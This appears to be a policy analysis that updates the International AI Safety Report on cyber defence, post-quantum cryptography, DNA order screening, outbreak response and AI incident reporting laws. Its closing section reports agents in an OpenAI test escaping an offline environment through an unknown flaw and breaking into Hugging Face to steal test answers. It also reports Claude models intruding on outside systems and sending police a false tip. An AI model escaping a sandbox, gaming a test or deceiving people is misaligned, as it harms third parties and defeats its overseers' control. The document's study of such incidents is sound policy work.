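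Companies that repair their own code move faster. According to Anthropic's update, customers of its Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mainly because they did not have to go through volunteers. AI can also write more of the patches, as it already does for many Glasswing partners. However, The Hacker News cites work by the security firms 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new flaws, so someone still has to review them. Cornelißen's own, much smaller project checks every finding before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported. He does not present this as a general solution, since checking takes time and limits how many flaws the project can report, but the result suggests that maintainers act on reports they can trust.

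### Installing patches and limiting damage

A patch protects only those who install it, and attackers have become quicker to exploit unpatched flaws. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated that the average time to exploit a flaw after its patch was released fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be using. Both figures predate Mythos and they cover different sets of flaws, but the gap is large enough to show that finding flaws sooner won't protect an organisation that takes two months to update.

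Browsers can install updates automatically, but updating is harder for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. A water company may have to wait for planned maintenance before it can restart a controller. A hospital may need the manufacturer's approval before it changes the software in a scanner, and some manufacturers no longer exist. Kovacs reports that Anthropic began working with 11 firms that protect operational technology in October. Better models could help these firms decide which machines need attention first, but technicians still have to update or replace the machines.

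Operators that install patches faster by testing them less are less exposed to attackers but more exposed to their suppliers' mistakes. CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update, for example, reached customers automatically. A common compromise is to update a few machines first and the rest a day or two later.

Divided networks and offline backups don't depend on a patch, so they limit the damage from flaws that nobody has reported and protect old machines that will never be patched. A hospital that cannot update a scanner, for example, can keep it on a separate part of the network. Anthropic's advice to network defenders in May was similarly conventional: secure default settings, multi-factor authentication and thorough logs, as well as faster patching. This supports the report's choice of measures, because Anthropic has the most advanced tool for finding flaws and still recommended precautions that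 work when flaws remain.

### Rewriting old programs

Programmers can remove a whole class of software flaws by switching languages, rather than fixing each flaw individually. C lets programmers manage memory directly, and small mistakes in doing so cause many of the most serious vulnerabilities. Rust, a newer language, has rules that prevent most of these mistakes before the program runs. But human programmers would need decades to translate the huge amount of existing C code.

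DARPA's TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) programme is trying to automate this work and produce Rust code as good as a skilled programmer would write. *The Great Refactor*, another 2025 proposal from the Institute for Progress, calls for large-scale, AI-assisted rewriting of important open-source code. The report cites TRACTOR as an example of public funding and says that AI shows potential for converting old code, but it gives no results from either project.

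*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) provides evidence that AI can translate large programs quickly. Jarred Sumner describes how one engineer supervising Claude took 11 days to move Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust. The program had about 535,000 lines. Like C, Zig leaves memory management largely to the programmer, so the case is relevant to TRACTOR's aim.

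Bun is also a favourable case, because Sumner created it and knew the code well, and his company belongs to Anthropic, which makes Claude. The engineers responsible for a thirty-year-old control system at a power station may have no one to ask why the original program behaves as it does. A translated program has to reproduce even the undocumented behaviour that other machines rely on, and showing this could take much longer than the translation. Rust also doesn't prevent errors of logic, such as a missing password check. Rewriting therefore seems most promising for widely used libraries with thorough tests, where one careful translation can protect many organisations.

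### Replacing cryptography

In February 2026, the report gave breaking encryption as an example of a task beyond AI, because it requires precise numerical reasoning. That example is already out of date. On 2 December, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. The details are secret. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts agreed there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still move to new methods quickly.

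Those new methods are post-quantum cryptography, which aims to resist both ordinary computers and future quantum computers. Governments had been planning the change for years because a large quantum computer could break much of today's encryption. The NSA has now urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up the change immediately. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies joined the call for faster adoption. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also asked organisations to act urgently, in line with its existing timelines.

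The US deadlines show how slow the last steps of the chain can be. An executive order of June 2026 requires agencies to use post-quantum methods to protect their most important systems, for exchanging keys by 2030 and for digital signatures by 2031. Agencies have until 2035 to complete the transition. Cryptography is built into websites, bank cards, satellites and industrial controllers, and an organisation has to find all the places it uses old methods before it can fully replace them.

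Delay is harmful even if no one can break the encryption today. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. If a medical record must stay private for 20 years and attackers could break its encryption ten years from now, it is already too late to protect a copy stolen today. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency also warned that some equipment bought now may be impossible to secure later.

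The new post-quantum standards may also need replacing. Days before the announcement, Anthropic published an AI-discovered result on lattice cryptography, which underlies several of them. The company said the result had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in some lattice methods. Matishak and Martin say it was unclear whether the agencies were referring to this work. The NSA left the lattice-based standards unchanged.

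*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) concludes that readiness means being able to switch algorithms rather than trusting any particular one. This is a good example of adaptation in the report's sense. A water company that buys controllers with replaceable cryptography will be better prepared for the next discovery, whichever algorithm it affects, even without knowing what the AI companies told the government.

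### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

The offence-defence balance is the relative advantage of attackers and defenders in a given domain. Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on it remains uncertain because the same capabilities help both sides. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe make the question more precise in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019). They argue that in some domains, growing investment by both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later. For example, an army with few soldiers leaves gaps along its border, but once it can cover the whole border, further growth on both sides no longer gives invaders new gaps to use.

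A simplified calculation shows how this could work for software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and that attackers and defenders each have the same chance *p* of finding any one of them, independently of each other. If defenders repair everything they find, the expected number of flaws left for attackers to use is

100 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If attackers and defenders each find 10% of 100 flaws, attackers have nine they can use. If each side finds 50%, attackers have 25, so better tools have made things worse. But at 90%, the number falls back to nine, because defenders have already repaired most of what attackers find.

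This result assumes that repair is immediate and complete, which the evidence from 2026 contradicts. Let *r* be the share of the flaws defenders find that they repair on real machines before attackers can use them. Attackers are then left with 100 × *p* × (1 − *rp*) flaws.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Defenders repair all they find | Defenders repair half | Defenders repair 12% |
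|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 | 80.3 |

In this model, the number of usable flaws peaks when *p* equals 1/(2*r*). If defenders manage to repair in time only half or fewer of the flaws they find, that number never falls, however good the tools become, and the later phase that favours defenders never arrives. The 12% column uses the share from Anthropic's November count. That share is too pessimistic for the reasons above, but too optimistic in one respect, because flaws count as patched before anyone has installed the patch.

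Early access lets defenders search with better tools than attackers have. Attackers who find 10% of 100 flaws have ten to use. If defenders find 90% of the same 100, attackers are left with about nine when defenders repair 12% of what they find, and one when they repair all of it. Nearly all the benefit of a head start therefore comes from repairs completed before it ends. In June, Anthropic expected other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months.

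According to VulnCheck, Anthropic found 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, and attackers have so far exploited only two of them. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Defenders found these flaws first, and many have patches. A better test would count the flaws that attackers discovered with their own tools, which VulnCheck's figure leaves out.

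The tools attackers could use have improved. The report stated that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multistage attacks. A few months later, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks from start to finish, according to Anthropic's May update. AI agents also broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026.

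As the report says, it is uncertain whether AI will favour attackers or defenders across society as a whole, but the evidence now supports firmer conclusions about particular kinds of software. Mozilla can find hundreds of flaws, repair them and send users the new version within weeks, so better tools probably favour defenders there. Volunteers who maintain a small library face more reports than they can handle, and a water company may run the same controller for decades. For them, AI that finds flaws faster is likely to favour attackers until the flaws are repaired. More money for maintainers and for replacing old equipment would help these defenders more than another model that finds flaws.

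## Screening DNA orders and detecting outbreaks

A biological attack requires physical materials, unlike a cyberattack on a hospital, which takes little more than a laptop. Even if an AI model explains how a pathogen works, an attacker still has to obtain the materials and succeed in the laboratory. Some of those materials come from companies that can refuse to sell them, which is why the row on biological attacks in the report's table of resilience measures begins with screening DNA orders.

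Biologists often buy synthetic DNA, which companies make to order from a sequence the customer sends. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, call synthesis the key chokepoint because it is where a digital sequence becomes physical genetic material. (Nucleic acids are DNA and its relative RNA.) Checking orders at this point works the same way whether the customer used an AI model with safeguards, an open-weight model without them, or no AI at all.

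However, screening cannot be the only barrier. In *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) note that, according to biosecurity specialists, ordering DNA is only the first step of a complicated process, which is reassuring, but people can also obtain pathogens in ways that screening does not affect. The report's row also covers chemical attacks, which DNA screening does not prevent.

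### How a provider checks an order

Concern about synthetic DNA grew after 2002, when researchers in New York made poliovirus from its published sequence without starting from a live virus. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* had a small, harmless fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. DNA companies had already begun to screen orders voluntarily, and after the article they formed industry groups to agree on common practices.

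A provider first checks whether the customer and their institution exist and whether they have a legitimate use for the order. Software then compares the ordered sequence with a database of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds a match, a person reviews it and may ask the customer for more information. The provider can then fill the order, refuse it or report it to the authorities.

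Human review is necessary because matching orders are often legitimate. A vaccine researcher may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, and harmless organisms share some of their DNA with harmful ones. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a year and its software flags 1% of them. Its staff must then review 1,000 orders, and quite possibly none comes from an attacker.

Epstein and colleagues describe how the expense of this work divided the industry in 2009. Two of the largest manufacturers proposed replacing human review with an automatic comparison against a predefined list of dangerous sequences, which they would update regularly. This would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough, and they withdrew the proposal within months after criticism. Cost is still a problem because, as DNA becomes cheaper, each order brings in less money to pay for checking it. One response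 is to make the software free. *Closing the implementation gap* (2026), an article on European rules, describes an open-source screening tool from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which small companies can use instead of developing their own.

It is hard to show how well screening works because attacks are so rare that their absence proves little, and providers rarely learn what a refused customer intended. The best available evidence comes from tests in which researchers place realistic orders and see how providers respond. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) describes goals that Sentinel Bio, a charitable funder, has set for 2030. The funder wants more than 80% of companies that supply synthetic DNA or the machines that make it to screen both orders and customers. It also wants 90% of providers to identify sequences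 of concern correctly in realistic tests.

Even if the industry meets the first goal, up to a fifth of companies will not be screening fully. Sentinel Bio therefore also aims for public information to leave attackers unsure which providers might fill a dangerous order. That is sensible, but it means that outsiders will never see the most useful evidence about how well screening works, since a detailed list of failures would also help attackers.

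### Screening software and AI-designed proteins

Screening software has traditionally looked for DNA that resembles known sequences of concern. AI protein design tools can change a protein's sequence considerably in ways intended to preserve its function. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the software would still recognise dangerous proteins after such changes.

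Researchers used an open-source AI tool to generate over 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, according to Heise's *Study: Potentially dangerous AI-generated proteins are not always recognised*. Thousands passed undetected. The researchers then worked with the companies to write and deploy updates. According to a summary on *The Paraphrase Project*, a page by co-author Eric Horvitz, the updates greatly improved the software's ability to identify sequences that companies should restrict.

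The undetected variants would not necessarily work as toxins, because changing a protein's sequence often stops it from functioning. But the study found a weakness in software that companies were relying on, before anyone is known to have exploited it. An update helps only where a provider installs it, and it does nothing at a company that does not screen orders.

The updates also started from proteins already known to be dangerous. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for scientists, said that a significant future challenge would be predicting which newly created proteins could be a concern. A database of known threats can't fully solve this problem, because software would have to estimate what an unfamiliar protein does, which is much harder than recognising that a protein resembles a known threat.

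### Screening law in late 2026

Rules on screening differ widely between countries. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* points out that no binding global standard requires all providers to follow the same procedures, so how closely an order is checked can depend more on where the customer places it than on how dangerous it is. An international technical standard has existed since 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that no country has to adopt it. Some laws are also incomplete. France, for example, has added synthetic DNA to its controls on dangerous microorganisms but has not told providers how to screen orders, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*.

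| | Rules in late 2026 | Who they cover | What may come next |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy of 5 November 2026 | Buyers with federal life sciences funding, and their suppliers | Full force in October 2027; bills in Congress to cover all suppliers |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance of October 2024 | All users and providers, without enforcement | Ministers are considering a legal requirement |
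| European Union | No common mandatory rules; proposal of December 2025 | Would cover all businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Adoption expected in 2027 |

American rules on DNA screening were unsettled when the International AI Safety Report came out. A 2024 framework had required researchers with federal funding to buy DNA from companies that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a stronger replacement, but the White House issued it 15 months late. The new policy requires suppliers to screen every order above a short minimum length with verified software, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation.

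The main improvement is verification, since suppliers largely vouched for themselves under the old framework. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now set screening standards and test whether screeners meet them, while the health department publishes a list of approved suppliers. Mehta and Hopkins warn that without validated tests, a screening mandate could become a compliance exercise that adds little security. NIST will also test suppliers by simulating attackers.

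The new policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. These machines bypass order screening because no company receives a DNA order to check. The policy requires them to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

Laboratories that break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. But private companies and individuals that take no federal money face no such penalty. NTI notes that suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may choose to screen everyone, whereas those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. This is a serious gap because an attacker is unlikely to have federal funding. A future administration could also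 revise the policy, and NIST's work depends on its budget.

Congress could close the gap, and both chambers have bipartisan bills. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers, signed a June 2026 open letter calling for mandatory screening. The Foundation for American Innovation, which helped organise the letter, describes it in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies have an interest in controls on DNA because another industry would bear the cost. The manufacturers' support is stronger evidence that the rules are workable. However, Mehta and Hopkins caution that large suppliers can afford compliance more easily than small ones and may gain from rules that burden their competitors.

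American screening rules could affect orders in other countries. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States buys 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and that requiring companies to screen in order to sell there could plausibly reduce risk from about half of global orders. The second estimate assumes that foreign companies that have to screen their American customers will screen all the others too. They may, because running two systems is inconvenient, but the new policy does not require it. China and India have no national screening rules, though large Chinese providers such as BGI have joined an industry consortium and attest that they screen.

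Britain and the EU are also considering stricter rules. The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* applies to everyone who buys or supplies synthetic DNA in the country, but is voluntary. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported in August that ministers were considering new legislation, and one option was to write screening into existing laws. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act, which goes furthest, would make screening mandatory, have member states audit providers and allow fines of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue.

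RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares three options that closely match these approaches: voluntary guidance, conditions attached to public funding, and mandatory regulation. Only mandatory regulation affects a supplier that has no publicly funded customers and does not want to screen.

### Detecting and containing an outbreak

If an attacker gets past every barrier, the next task is to notice the attack. Early detection networks collect signs of disease from sources such as doctors' reports, laboratory tests and wastewater. The value of an early warning depends on how fast the disease spreads. If cases double every four days, an alarm 12 days sooner lets the health service start its response with an eighth as many cases.

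Contact tracing and quarantine then slow the spread. Health workers find the people a patient may have infected and ask them to stay apart from others. If each patient would otherwise infect *R* people on average, an outbreak starts to shrink once these measures prevent more than this share of infections:

1 − 1/*R*

Stopping the spread of a disease with an *R* of 1.5 requires preventing just over a third of infections, while an *R* of 3 requires preventing more than two-thirds. Tracing can therefore stop one disease and fail against another, even if health workers do their jobs equally well. Tracing also often came too late for COVID-19, because many people infected others before they had any symptoms.

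COVID-19 is the largest recent test of these measures. *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), by Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, Michael McQuade and colleagues at Harvard, treats it as a stress test that exposed failures in existing monitoring systems. The pandemic is good evidence about weaknesses because hospitals and laboratories need much the same things whatever the origin of a disease. A country that could not count its cases or supply its nurses with masks in 2020 would probably have had the same trouble during an attack.

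The pandemic provides weaker evidence about how much each measure would help. Governments often introduced tracing, school closures and travel restrictions within weeks of each other, which makes their separate effects hard to measure. An attacker could also choose a pathogen to get around existing defences. Some agents do not spread between people. Contact tracing would not have contained the anthrax mailed in the United States in 2001, for example, but antibiotics could protect people who had been exposed.

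After a deliberate attack, investigators also have to work out who did it. CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, reports that participants in its biosecurity workshop widely expected attackers to use biological agents covertly. Doctors might at first mistake an attack for a natural outbreak. Quick attribution helps deter attacks, because a state that expects investigators to identify it has more reason to fear retaliation. COVID-19 is a discouraging precedent, as scientists and intelligence agencies were still arguing about its origin years later.

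Bengio and colleagues report that research indicates general-purpose AI systems may support early detection, rapid response and containment. A system that detects unusual patterns still needs data from clinics and laboratories, and officials have to act on its warnings. Britain has begun to invest in both monitoring and AI. The Cabinet Office's *UK Biological Security Strategy: Implementation Report* (2026) set out a new approach to biosurveillance in July, and in October the government announced a laboratory that will use AI to strengthen the country's resilience to biological threats. *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts the backing at up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments, but it is too early for results.

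### Stockpiles and faster medicines

Stockpiles are most useful when their contents work against many threats. Masks and ventilators help with most respiratory diseases, and an antibiotic may treat infections from several kinds of bacteria, but a vaccine usually protects against one disease or a few related ones. Supplies also expire, so a government has to keep paying to replace them even if no outbreak comes.

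When no stockpiled medicine can treat a pathogen, a country needs to develop a new medicine quickly. Bengio and colleagues write that AI could help by accelerating research on medical countermeasures, which are the vaccines, drugs and equipment that protect people in a health emergency. COVID-19 shows both the promise and the main limit of this approach. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise the vaccine until December. Most of the time in between went into testing and manufacturing, so even a perfect AI designer would have saved only a few days.

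AI might save more time with a less familiar pathogen. Researchers had studied related coronaviruses for years before 2020, so they already knew which part of the virus to target. Without such knowledge, designing a vaccine could take much longer. Even so, much of the delay would remain, because regulators need evidence from human trials and factories need time to make millions of doses.

In *Harnessing synthetic biology for the future of biosecurity*, Karen Polizzi of Imperial College London describes how her team uses yeast to make virus-like particles more cheaply. These protein shells imitate a virus and provoke an immune response but contain none of its genetic material. Work like this would also help against natural epidemics.

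### Whether biology favours the attacker

The report leaves open whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in software. It is more pessimistic about biology, citing one study for the view that attackers currently have the advantage and that AI may increase it. That study, *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), is by Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. It identifies and describes "high-level asymmetries", or general differences between the positions of attackers and defenders, according to its subtitle.

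*Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, an essay about the study, compares biology with cybersecurity, where an attacker needs only one overlooked flaw while defenders have to protect everything. In biology, an attacker needs only one pathogen, whereas a government developing vaccines has to prepare for many and cannot know which to expect. Defenders also have to follow safety rules that an attacker ignores. For example, a vaccine has to be safe for millions of healthy people, which is a large part of why trials take so long.

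A list of such differences shows whether each one favours attack or defence, but combining them into an overall balance takes judgement. "Favoured" does not mean that an attack would probably succeed, because most attackers may still fail in the laboratory, even if those who succeed would be very hard to stop. The report's wording, that the study "suggests" an offensive advantage, is suitably cautious. The report uses the finding to warn that AI research meant for defence could unintentionally make attacks easier, but it does not explain which asymmetries cause the problem or which of them a government could change.

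The best reply to the study is that attackers have some of their advantage only because nobody has combined the defences that already exist. CGSR concludes that the technologies for a robust defence are now "largely available" but are not yet part of a layered system. Polizzi argues that the tools that make attacks easier also let authorities respond faster. Neither argument contradicts RAND's finding, which describes the balance today. Aveggio, the study's lead author, evidently does not see the attacker's advantage as a reason to give up, and is also an author of RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (2026), the proceedings of a workshop where 22 specialists developed countermeasures.

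Some measures burden attackers more than defenders. DNA screening is one, since a legitimate laboratory can answer a supplier's questions and an attacker may not be able to. Tiered access to data could work similarly. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a proposal to let only legitimate scientists use the biological datasets most open to misuse, while still producing the data that medical research needs. However, access rules can slow science, and they cannot restrict data people have already downloaded.

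The reply is more convincing for screening than for medicines. Screening mostly needs wider adoption, which a law could bring about within a few years. But a law cannot produce a vaccine for an unknown pathogen, and if AI helps attackers before it shortens trials and manufacturing, their advantage over medical defenses will grow.

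## Reporting and sharing AI incidents

In AI incident reporting, someone who knows that an AI system has failed or been misused tells an organisation that can investigate, look for similar cases and warn others. It works like the rules in many countries that require doctors to report certain infectious diseases, so that other hospitals can be alerted after one unusual case.

Bengio and colleagues treat incident reports as both a resilience measure and a source of evidence. They write that systematic data on how often AI causes harm and how serious that harm is remains limited for most risks. In the months after the report came out, AI agents from four companies broke into outside systems during tests. These incidents were the first serious trial of the new reporting laws.

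### What reporting is for

A report can help the company involved fix a fault and warn others exposed to the same one. Hundreds of businesses may build products on one model, so a fault one of them discovers is probably present in the others' products too. Reports also become more informative as they accumulate. One wrong answer from a medical chatbot may be bad luck, but forty similar reports from different hospitals suggest a flaw in the model.

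*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which preceded the state's AI safety law, adds that incident reporting does not require regulators to decide beforehand which harms to look for. This is an advantage with a technology whose failures are hard to predict. The report also argues that reporting is relatively cheap because companies bear a cost only when something goes wrong. That leaves out the cost of the continuous monitoring companies need to notice incidents.

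The law that followed, SB 53, is partly a response to the evidence dilemma, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report. (Its authors include Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report.) Lawmakers who do not yet know which safety rules work can still require companies to disclose the evidence needed to write later rules.

Reporting can also help hold companies responsible, but this can conflict with learning from incidents. A nurse who expects punishment for a mistake has a reason to keep quiet about it, while the patient may want someone held responsible. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examined nine American industries, from nuclear power to healthcare, and found that few reporting systems pursue both goals. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need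 a separate system for each.

### What to report, and to whom

Designers of a reporting system have to decide what counts as an incident. Wei and Heim classify events by how close they come to causing harm. Suppose a company's test environment has an internet connection it should not have. This is a hazard, and it becomes a hazardous situation when the company runs an AI agent there. If the agent reaches an outside website but does no damage, the event is a near miss. If it steals data, that is a harm event. Wei and Heim count only near misses and harm events as incidents.

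Near misses are far more common than serious harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Another estimate is that up to 300 near misses occur for every harmful event. If AI incidents are at all similar, a law that covers only serious harm will miss nearly all the events people could learn from.

A reporting rule that covers every near miss could make the useful reports hard to find, and a vague rule is easy to evade. American car manufacturers resisted investigations by denying that faults were related to safety, and one of them later recalled vehicles for the same faults. Exemptions also let companies avoid reporting. Some US states did not require companies to report thefts of encrypted data, so companies did not disclose them even when the thieves had also taken the key. Consumer complaints about data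 breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

Developers know most about their own models, but other people may notice a problem first. In a European poll, consumers took faulty products to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time and to a government agency 10% of the time. A patient who gets dangerous advice from a hospital's chatbot will probably complain to the hospital, which may not know whose model it is using. Wei and Heim therefore recommend several reporting channels for users, employees and companies, with a way to pass reports from one channel to another.

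The choice of recipient affects what people are willing to report. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) want reports to go to government bodies that can keep them secure, understand them, act on them and remain impartial. Only governments would receive the details of how a company trained its model. Other developers and independent experts would also learn about harms, near misses, dangerous capabilities and safeguards. A developer would receive this information only if it shared its own, so that companies could not learn from their rivals while hiding their own failures.

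This arrangement would spread warnings among the leading developers, but the hospital with the faulty chatbot would not receive them. Someone would still have to write a version that the developers' customers can use.

Another trade-off is between speed and completeness, since a company rarely understands an incident on the day it happens. Wei and Heim suggest that companies send a short notice soon after discovery and a fuller report once they have investigated.

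### The example of aviation

Advocates of AI incident reporting often point to aviation. American aviation workers have sent more than two million reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1975. NASA runs the system and removes identifying details from reports, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates the airlines, generally cannot use a report to punish the person who sent it. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that international aviation rules require investigation of near misses without assigning blame.

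Pooling reports is most valuable for rare faults. If a fault causes one incident in every million flights, an airline with 100,000 flights a year will see it about once a decade and may dismiss it. A hundred such airlines that pool their reports will see it about ten times a year. Hospitals that use the same AI system could find its rare errors by pooling reports too, even if no single hospital sees enough cases to recognise a pattern.

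American railways tried to copy the system, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of 800 companies took part, and some of those then withdrew because they considered it ineffective. Confidentiality and a neutral host were evidently not enough to secure wide participation.

Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would cooperate the way airlines have, because the developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical details. AI also causes harm in many industries at once, so no single regulator sees all of it. And unlike plane crashes, AI incidents can go unnoticed, such as when an AI agent misuses a website.

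Voluntary reporting is therefore useful alongside a legal duty to report, but it is a poor substitute. Device manufacturers, who are legally required to report, submit an estimated 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database. Some evidence also suggests that mandatory reporting reduces harm. One study found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful.

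### The rules in late 2026

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to tell the European Commission's AI Office about serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. A separate duty covers "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. For these, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), both the provider and the organisation using the system report to national authorities.

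The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice defines "undue delay" in days. Companies that sign it also promise to update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and to send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta declined to sign when the Code came out in 2025.

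| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers report | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights | Certain events that cause injury, death or catastrophic damage; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Same definition as California |
| Recipient | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | State authorities |
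| Time limit | Under the Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |

Bengio and colleagues call the Code non-binding and say it is too early to assess its effect on resilience. Both statements are accurate, but the Act itself imposes the duty to report, so the duty also applies to Meta. A company that does not follow the Code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

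The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

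By November, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission evidently still lacked basic facts months after the first incidents. It also has few people to analyse what it receives, with only 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

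In the United States, New York and Illinois have followed California with similar laws. Foxxe Labs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark* presents New York's 72-hour limit as more demanding than Europe's rules, which is true for most kinds of incident. However, the Code allows only two days to report incidents involving critical infrastructure, and the European definition covers many more kinds of harm.

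Most other countries have no such duty. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) recorded 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting serious incidents, and 78 confirmed absences of such provisions. Britain had 44 provisions on AI governance overall but only two on incident reporting. China has required AI services to report illegal content since 2023, though that rule concerns chatbot output more than accidents.

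The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor collects and classifies news stories about AI incidents from around the world. It covers countries with no reporting law, but it can find only what journalists have already published. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) proposes a common format with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. A shared format lets analysts combine reports from different countries without first checking whether agencies define "serious" the same way.

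### The incidents of 2026

The cases that companies disclosed between July and October show how people actually learn about AI incidents.

| Incident | How it became public | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the breach; OpenAI then identified its agents as the cause | 16 and 21 July |
| Claude models broke into outside systems in four cases | Anthropic disclosed them | 30 July to 9 September |
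| Models from Meta and Google entered other companies' systems | The companies confirmed it | August and September |
| A Claude model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police | Anthropic disclosed it after about two months | October |

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-weight models, found that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Five days after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment without internet access, with some safeguards switched off. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get out, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

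OpenAI also informed the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable under the AI Act, but that future incidents may not be. California, however, said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold in its own law, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

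Arnold and Llerena explain why the threshold is hard to meet. Three of the four kinds of incident in the Californian definition require actual harm, and one of those three requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but it is debatable whether they deceived anyone, and the link to a future catastrophe is even weaker.

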